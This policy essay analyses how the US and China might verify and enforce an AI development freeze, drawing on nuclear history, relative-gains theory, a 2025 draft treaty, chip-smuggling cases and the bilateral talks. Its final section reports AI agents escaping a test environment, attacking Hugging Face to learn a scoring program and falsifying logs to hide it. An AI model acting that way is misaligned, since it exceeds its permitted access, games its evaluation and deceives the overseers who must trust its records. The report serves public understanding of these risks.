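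Openly inspected hardware would deal most directly with the H20 dispute, in which Nvidia issued a denial and asked Beijing to take its word. Engineers from both countries could examine the design of a tracking component, then cut open randomly chosen chips to check that they matched it, looking for any hidden way to receive commands. These inspections would delay new chips more than they would delay any operation, and they would expose trade secrets and perhaps flaws that attackers could use. Inspecting the hardware would not be enough, because identical hardware can work in different ways, as the radar's two modes showed. Inspectors would also have to check the software and every later update, or the component would have to reject all updates, which would leave its flaws unrepaired.

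Li and Wu both preferred limits on range or number as the remedy for South Korea. They wanted to replace the American radar with the less powerful Israeli Green Pine, which South Korea already owned and which Wu said had a range of 500 km. Li thought this would not reduce South Korea's protection against the North. Lewis doubted that the Green Pine could work with THAAD's interceptors without modification, and he saw little incentive for anyone to make it compatible.

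Numerical limits can be contentious too. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States and objected when the Americans insisted on 60. Its spokesman said the missing ten percent would make an American attack possible, and Jervis notes American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio endangered Japan's supremacy in its home waters. A cap on how many chips a joint system could disable in a day might lead to a similar dispute. A low cap would protect a country's chips but might make the system too slow to stop one large banned project.

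Limiting precision looks more promising for location checks. A check that reports only which country a chip is in would work quickly and catch most smuggling across borders without giving anyone the address of a Chinese data centre. The signal-delay method is already imprecise, and a neutral body could run the servers and report only the chips that fail. Inspectors would still need addresses to find a forbidden project inside a country, but they could request them case by case.

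## Asking the weaker power to enforce a freeze: the Baruch Plan and a 2025 draft AI agreement

Even well-designed safeguards would not remove China's main reason to refuse a freeze, which is that it would stop Chinese developers while they are behind. Beijing would then have to help keep everyone else from advancing. The United States made a similar proposal to the Soviet Union in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

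### What Baruch asked of Moscow

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the 12-country UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, control the world's uranium and thorium, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. The authority would spread its plants around the world and license harmless work, such as making radioactive tracers.

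The order of the steps favoured Washington. Countries would first agree on the controls, put them into operation and set the punishments. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how, and Baruch set no date for this. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviets would probably have had to show foreigners their deposits while the Americans still had bombs.

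Baruch also wanted to punish violators without giving any great power a veto. He estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate. The State Department report on which he based his plan had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. Without a veto, a majority could punish Moscow. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviets, points out that the majority sided with Washington.

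Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month. Controls would come later, and each country would punish its own violators. The plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs at once and the Soviets to give up nothing. In *501.BC Atomic/6–2646* (Smith, 1946), the American ambassador in Moscow called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said the basic issue was inspection. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, doubted that a ban alone would work. He recalled that 30 countries had signed a 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, and that all the major states had gone on researching these weapons,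 according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

The Soviet Union later made some concessions on inspection. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Soviet scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned in October that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko again objected to losing the veto, as Kihss (1946) reported in *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviets could block it in the Security Council. They tested their own bomb on 29 August 1949.

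### Bad terms, or no possible terms

The American terms may be partly to blame. Baruch asked a country without a bomb to open its territory and give up its veto in return for a promise that the United States would disarm later. Even delegates who applauded his speech called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

Stalin may also have been unwilling to accept any terms. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

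The evidence for Stalin's unwillingness is stronger, though Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin therefore refused partly because he doubted American honesty, and Washington could have tested that doubt by destroying some bombs early. Even this would probably have failed, because Moscow had good reason to expect its own bomb soon. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A country that expects to catch up that quickly has little reason to stop. The American terms mattered mainly because they made refusal easy to defend and let Gromyko propose a ban that sounded more generous.

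China is in a different position because it already has advanced AI and is only some months behind the United States. Beijing has Stalin's reason to refuse a freeze if it expects to catch up, but if it expects to fall further behind, a freeze would keep the gap from widening. The American chip controls that Beijing resents might therefore make a freeze more attractive to it, if it expected them to last.

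### Why a freeze that helps both can still fail

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states reject deals that would benefit them if a rival would benefit more. He feared that the rival could later turn its larger gain into military or bargaining power. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the weight it gives to the gap between them. A state that ignores its rival has a k of zero. Between enemies k is high.

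Suppose a freeze makes disaster less likely for both countries and also locks in the American lead. In invented numbers, the freeze is worth 3 to China and 9 to the United States, compared with zero for each without a deal. If China's k is 0.25, its U is 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and it accepts. If its k is 1, its U is 3 − 6 = −3, and it refuses a deal that would have made it safer. The threshold is a k of 0.5. The gap raises U for the United States, to 9 + 6 = 15 if its k is 1, so American enthusiasm for a freeze could make Beijing suspicious.

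A gap like this also raises the trust threshold. In the original illustration, if resentment of the American lead lowered joint enforcement's value to China (R) from 10 to 7, China would need to be 89 percent sure of American honesty, up from 67 percent.

Robert Powell replied to Grieco in 1991 that a gap in gains matters when the rival could turn it into military force. If war would be too destructive for either side to consider, a state can accept the smaller share. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which should keep k, their sensitivity to such gaps, low. But a much more capable AI might find missile submarines or disable command systems, so a lead in such AI could threaten China's ability to retaliate. On Powell's reasoning, Beijing might prefer to freeze AI at a level where a lead of a few months has little military value, rather than race to a level where the same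 lead could be decisive.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that the fear of unequal gains obstructs cooperation between two states. But he found that it matters much less with more than two competitors, partly because a state that refuses a deal with one rival may lose ground to the others. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about unequal gains. He accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the problem, and Snidal answered with a further proof.

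Snidal's argument gives only limited support to joint policing. Two states should cooperate more easily when they face outsiders, and the United States and China would both face third-party developers. But if they held those developers back, each would again have only one serious competitor, and the gap between the two countries would matter more. Safety from a banned AI is also a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. A research summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded projects, claims that Snidal's conclusions don't hold for public goods.

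### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement with the 1968 nuclear treaty in mind, but the draft treats the United States and China as equals. The two countries would at first be the only members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day.

The draft limits AI training by counting floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. New training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could read the code and data there but not take copies away. Smaller runs would face no controls. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could retrain them with no more than 10²³ operations. By the middle of 2025,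 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would track new chips and check what their owners used them for. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

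Limits on computing are not enough by themselves, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. The draft therefore bans research into training general AI more efficiently or across many small sites. It also bans work on better AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Members would have to deny chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. They would also have to assist measures against forbidden projects in those states, or at least not impede them, but they would have no duty to look for such projects. China could meet these terms by enforcing its export rules and otherwise standing aside. That makes the agreement easier for China to join, but it would leave the United States doubting China's effort.

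To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger barriers, including switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, and moving key facilities to third countries that could confiscate them.

The draft handles the veto differently from Baruch's plan, though not always better. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of itself. But any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage or even bomb it as a last resort, including on another member's territory, and the others would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate. The council would review the attack only afterwards, by consensus, so either power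 could block a finding against itself. Beijing would be accepting that the United States could attack Chinese data centres based on Washington's own judgment of the evidence. China would have the same right against American data centres, but the power with better cyber forces and more allies could use that right more easily.

### What each power would give up

China would lose most from the ban on chip research. Its chip industry is behind, and the draft would forbid it to catch up by designing better AI chips or learning to make them. China could buy chipmaking equipment from other members only with the council's consensus, which would require American consent. The American companies' better models would stay in service, and China would have no right to use them. Beijing would therefore be enforcing, against its own companies and others, an agreement that kept China behind the United States.

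China would gain too. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, reversing current American policy on the most advanced chips. Chinese developers would no longer have to worry about a third country overtaking them. China would also be safe from an American breakthrough, which may matter more to Beijing than everything else in the draft.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This slightly overstates the loss, because American companies would keep their better models and chip designs. But they could no longer use their much larger stock of chips to extend their lead, and their owners would lose the profits they expected from doing so. Inspections would also disadvantage the United States, because Chinese inspectors would learn more from American training code than American inspectors would from Chinese code.

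The American advantage from keeping old models might also shrink if negotiators decided that some were too dangerous to run freely, because most of the losses would fall on American companies. Scher and colleagues allowed companies to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research themselves. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

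### Amodei's slowdown and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He proposed safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and more international cooperation. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

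His position is consistent from Washington's point of view. A leader that slows down alone needs its rival to stay behind, or the rival will overtake it and the caution will be wasted. But Beijing would see the Americans slowing down a little while using chip controls to slow China down a lot.

China's foreign ministry replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

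Like the Soviet Union in 1946, Beijing may have been rejecting either the terms or the whole idea. The proposal included a ban on selling it chips, so we can infer little from its answer about how it would treat an equal freeze. Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. But Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development and that the government regards AI as a source of growth and national power, so better terms would also have to overcome this support for rapid development.

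### Paying the trailing power

Compensation can make a deal like the one in the example acceptable to China, because a transfer from the leader both raises China's gain and narrows the gap. With a k of 1, if the United States transfers 1 unit to China, their gains become 8 and 4. China's U rises from −3 to 4 − 4 = 0, so it no longer loses by accepting. The same transfer lowers the American U from 15 to 12. If the United States valued continued racing at more than 12, no transfer could satisfy both. Compensation therefore works only if the leader also has serious doubts about racing.

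Benefits that both countries share could also win China over, but they would have to be larger than a direct transfer. The draft would allow work on medicine, self-driving cars and other limited uses, and Baruch likewise offered the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. A joint medical programme worth an extra 3 to each country would also bring China's U to zero, but the gap would stay at 6. The programme would have to be worth three times as much to China as the direct transfer, and the United States would have to gain the same amount as China. The programme would help more if China got the larger share of the benefits.

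Access to American models would narrow the gap faster. American companies could serve Chinese users from their own data centres, but Washington could cut them off, as it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Beijing would not give up much for a service that a single order could end. If the companies handed over the models' parameters instead, China could keep them whatever happened later. The United States would have given everything it promised before seeing how strictly China enforced the freeze, and if the freeze collapsed, Chinese developers would resume development from the American level.

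Relaxed chip controls fall in between. China is short of computing power, and chips under inspection could run permitted models for its businesses and hospitals. Washington could deliver them each year and stop if China enforced the freeze badly. Unlike a single transfer of model parameters, this would give Beijing a continuing reason to police others. But chips that run models can also train them, so each delivery would help China to break out of the freeze later, which Amodei wants to avoid. Beijing may also not want to depend on American chips that it suspects of having back doors. It might prefer the right to develop its own chips up to the current American standard, but that would require an exception to the draft's ban on chip research.

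Letting China catch up would deal with the gap most directly. The two governments could set the limit at the level of the best American models on the day of the freeze, stop American developers there, and let Chinese developers continue until they reached it. If this split the gains in the example evenly, at 6 each, China's U would be 6 however much it cared about the gap. China would also have a better reason to enforce the limit, because it would be protecting a lead it shared. With a k of 1, Washington's own U would fall from 15 to 6, so whether it agreed would depend on how much it feared going beyond the limit.

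The ceiling would be hard to enforce while China was still catching up to the American level. Chinese laboratories would be doing research that the agreement forbids elsewhere, and nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training it. A Chinese developer aiming for the American level might exceed it by accident, or exceed it deliberately and claim it was an accident. Inspectors could reduce this risk by approving only small steps and testing each model before allowing the next. France or India would also ask for the right to catch up, and China would have to refuse them while its own developers were still doing so.

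## AI projects in third countries: smuggled chips, rented computing and open models

Some Chinese companies already rent American chips in third countries, and some obtain smuggled chips through third countries. Meanwhile, the United States is helping Gulf monarchies fill data centres with chips that it won't let China buy. None of this is strictly covert outsourcing, because the two powers have not yet forbidden any AI project. But the same brokers, ports and data centres would still exist after an agreement, and both governments have already drawn conclusions from them.

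### A smuggling route through Taiwan and South-East Asia

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without export licences. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company that made the servers, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) says it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer of California, which is not a defendant.

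According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a figure for shipments to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. At 2025 prices, $510 million would buy around 16,000 Nvidia H100s, but the actual number of chips was probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

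When the manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly presented thousands of dummy servers that did not work. They used some of the dummies again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. Inspectors would have needed to switch on a random sample of the machines to detect the dummies, because counting boxes and reading labels would not have exposed them.

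Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw's case is pending and Chang is a fugitive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Both are presumed innocent. Sun's plea doesn't establish who used the servers in China, and prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of taking part in their announcement of the plea.

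A smaller case has already led to guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (US Department of Justice, *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he routed them through Singapore and Malaysia, and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. Prosecutors have since accused three people of planning a smuggling route through Thailand (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). On 1 October 2026, they had a Californian arrested in a smuggling case involving more than $300 million worth of servers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026).

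Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has had more publicity than any of these, but prosecutors have not charged it. In the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), officials took the unusual step of describing an open investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the officials' timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the company still imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentions a claim that Megaspeed moved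 around $2 billion worth of chips into China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to it.

Intelligence memos alleged that Chinese spies had recruited Megaspeed's former chief executive to influence Nvidia. American officials disagree about the evidence, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* reports that China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely groundless". There is better evidence that restricted chips reach institutions Washington distrusts. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, traces some of them to universities on an American blacklist.

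A smuggled server breaks no Chinese promise, because China never agreed to enforce American export controls, which it regards as an attempt to hold it back. These cases also show that enforcement can fail even when a government wants it to work. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023 and was still fooling inspectors two years later, although the American government wanted to stop such shipments. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Washington should therefore not treat a similar leak through Chinese ports as proof of bad faith.

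### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. American rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer. The customer's engineers could then upload data, train a model remotely and download it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad. Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian data centre called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, and that its operator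 expects to serve a large Chinese technology company.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes.

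The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same estimate, citing TechCrunch.

That is far too few chips to match the leading American laboratories, but enough to matter under a freeze. MIRI's draft agreement would cap training at 10²⁴ operations. 750 H100s would reach that cap in about two weeks at the speed the draft assumes, or in about seven weeks at the slower speed DeepSeek achieved with V3. A Chinese company could therefore obey the American rule and still train a model that the draft would forbid.

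Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in America are exempt in these countries if their suppliers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies.

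Some provisions come close to a legal definition of covert outsourcing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule covers customers from other countries who are training models for Chinese companies. Suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't tell them, the government presumes they knew of the forbidden use. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. An AI agreement would need similar provisions.

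The rule does not ban renting, however. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which helps companies such as ByteDance but also lets a dishonest customer pass off other work as a recommendation system. A company could also try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several data centres. But the limit applies to the total across linked sites, so the company would have to keep them unconnected, which would make it hard to train one large model.

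Policing AI projects in third countries will depend heavily on the host countries. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Washington has threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence rules on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. It is therefore already pressing other countries to police AI chips, but it is doing so without China and its efforts are largely directed against China.

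Lawyers also disagree about what was legal before November. In the rule's preamble, officials claim that the old controls already applied if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about past renting "contestable". A Malaysian operator that followed its lawyers' advice in 2025 could now find that Washington thinks it broke the law. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to want an agreement's definitions settled before anyone enforced them.

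### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials who suspect the United States of building up its partners' AI capabilities can find evidence in public announcements. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. China could not buy these chips. G42 had earlier cut its ties to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers under American pressure.

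The American government also openly promotes AI exports to win allies. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed selling American chips, models and software as a package to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", and an executive order that month created a programme to do so. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate their supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign, and the UAE and Qatar joined a month later. China is not a member, and the members could one day decide together what to withhold from it.

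The November rule gives Beijing another grievance. An American laboratory can install any number of chips in Malaysia as long as its supplier reports them, while a data centre there needs a licence to rent more than about 750 chips to Chinese customers. If the two powers agreed to a freeze, the American laboratory would already have a site abroad where it could continue its work.

Cheap energy and Gulf money are reason enough for American laboratories to build abroad today, but a freeze would add a motive for evasion.

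China has fewer chips to offer its clients. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the announcement within days. Chinese influence spreads mainly through open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, although Singapore had signed up to Pax Silica by the end of that year. A university in Abu Dhabi and G42 also built their K2 Think model on Qwen and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. These countries have both American and Chinese patrons, as Pakistan did in the 1980s.

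Washington can stop the next delivery of chips to a third country, but Beijing can't take back a model that Singapore has already downloaded. A country that runs Qwen on Nvidia hardware therefore depends much more on the United States than on China, and Beijing could truthfully say that it had little power to restrain that country.

### What each government calls dangerous

American officials worry most about Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models in the same test complied with 8 percent. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, users can also remove the safeguards altogether.

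Americans also regard it as theft when Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all competitors, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Copying a rival is mainly a commercial offence, but it becomes a safety problem if the copy keeps the original's abilities without its safeguards.

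The third American concern is misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But the *AI Action Plan* also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, so Washington doesn't oppose publication in principle and objects mostly when the publisher is Chinese.

Chinese leaders describe the danger differently. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt other countries' AI supplies. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On this view, the main threat is a few American laboratories that keep their best models to themselves, and publishing models is part of the remedy. The argument suits Chinese companies, which win users by giving their models away, but many poorer countries have the same complaint.

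China's technical officials are closer to the American position than its leaders' speeches suggest. Their *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 warns that AI could escape human control and spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that criminals could use open models to build malicious ones. Experts from the two countries could probably draft a common list of harms, but they would find it harder to agree on which countries' projects pose them.

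The two governments are partly complaining about different stages of the same process, in which a closed laboratory develops a new ability, an open-weight developer reproduces it, and then anyone can use it. Washington blames the developer that publishes the ability, and Beijing blames the laboratory that tries to keep it to itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in December 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, and Epoch AI's later figure was at the low end of that range. With a delay this short, policing only the laboratories or only the open-weight developers would achieve little.

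### Four test projects

Washington sees the Abu Dhabi campus, which runs on American chips, as a success and worries mainly that its chips or computing might reach China. Beijing sees it as an American outpost. Neither would say that the models it might train make it dangerous, so they would not act together against it today. Under a freeze, Washington could stop a forbidden training run there by withholding chips and software, but that would punish a partner that had invested billions at Washington's invitation. Beijing would want its own inspectors there, and might get them if Chinese data centres abroad were open to the same inspections.

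**Mistral Large 4** appears on neither government's list. Washington counts France as an ally, while Beijing favours open models and would welcome a European alternative to the American laboratories. Yet Mistral is among the developers most likely to pass a frozen frontier. If Nuti is right that rivals reliably police only those they both fear, the United States and China would be slow to act against Mistral. They could agree more easily on a limit for all training runs, set before anyone knew which company would reach it first. Even then, Washington would have to do most of the enforcement and take most of the blame in Paris.

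Washington already treats a Chinese firm training AI models in South-East Asia as a threat, while Beijing regards it as ordinary business that the United States is trying to obstruct, so they would not agree to stop it now. In terms of the trust threshold, joint enforcement (R) would have a high value for Washington and a negative value for Beijing.

A freeze could change that, because a forbidden run in Malaysia would break the agreement just as one in Shanghai would. Washington could refuse licences for more chips, and Beijing could order the parent company to stop, neither of which requires force. They could count every run against the limits of the country where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, the test used in the November rule. Runs by American laboratories in Malaysia would then count against the American limit. Beijing would have to accept responsibility for Chinese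 companies abroad, and Washington would have to give up the advantage that its own companies now enjoy there. Beijing would probably refuse if the agreement also required it to enforce American chip controls, so negotiators would have to keep those controls separate from the freeze.

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* calls for joint work against misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and American officials want the same. If a criminal group were running a published model, the two governments could plausibly agree to share warnings, shut down servers and arrest the people involved. Chip controls would not help much, because a gang can run a large published model on one or two servers, far below the 750-chip limit.

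Washington and Beijing would still argue about the model. If the gang had used a Chinese one, Washington would want to restrict its publisher, and Beijing would insist that only the gang was to blame. The two governments may not work together even when they want to stop the same suspect, as they did in the case of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its chairman over scam compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The company denied wrongdoing. A Chinese government cybersecurity agency then suggested that American hackers had stolen the bitcoin. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested the chairman and sent him to China, while the United States kept the bitcoin.

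## The US–China AI talks, 2023–2026: what fear of losing control has produced

Washington and Beijing disagree about which AI projects are dangerous, but both have declared that humans must keep control of AI. Their officials first met in 2024 to discuss AI's risks, let the talks lapse, and resumed them in 2026 as AI models became much better at hacking. By early December the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they had announced no joint measures against anyone else's AI.

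### From Geneva to Beijing

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls that meeting a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

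In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already wanted a human in charge, and their diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

The talks restarted because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 the company announced that the model had found unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release it publicly. Selected organisations could use the model to repair their systems, but none were Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent announced a "protocol" to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This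 sounded like a limited form of joint policing. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue, but its spokesman talked about AI serving human progress and did not mention non-state actors.

### The Hugging Face attack

Until that summer, officials who worried about loss of control relied mostly on predictions. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and thought it had isolated them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined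 the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had broken into a hospital in Shanghai, Beijing would have spent about a week investigating an attack from the United States that Washington could not explain. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could convince the other that such an incident was not deliberate. The falsified logs add to his doubt, because an honest government might unknowingly hand over false evidence.

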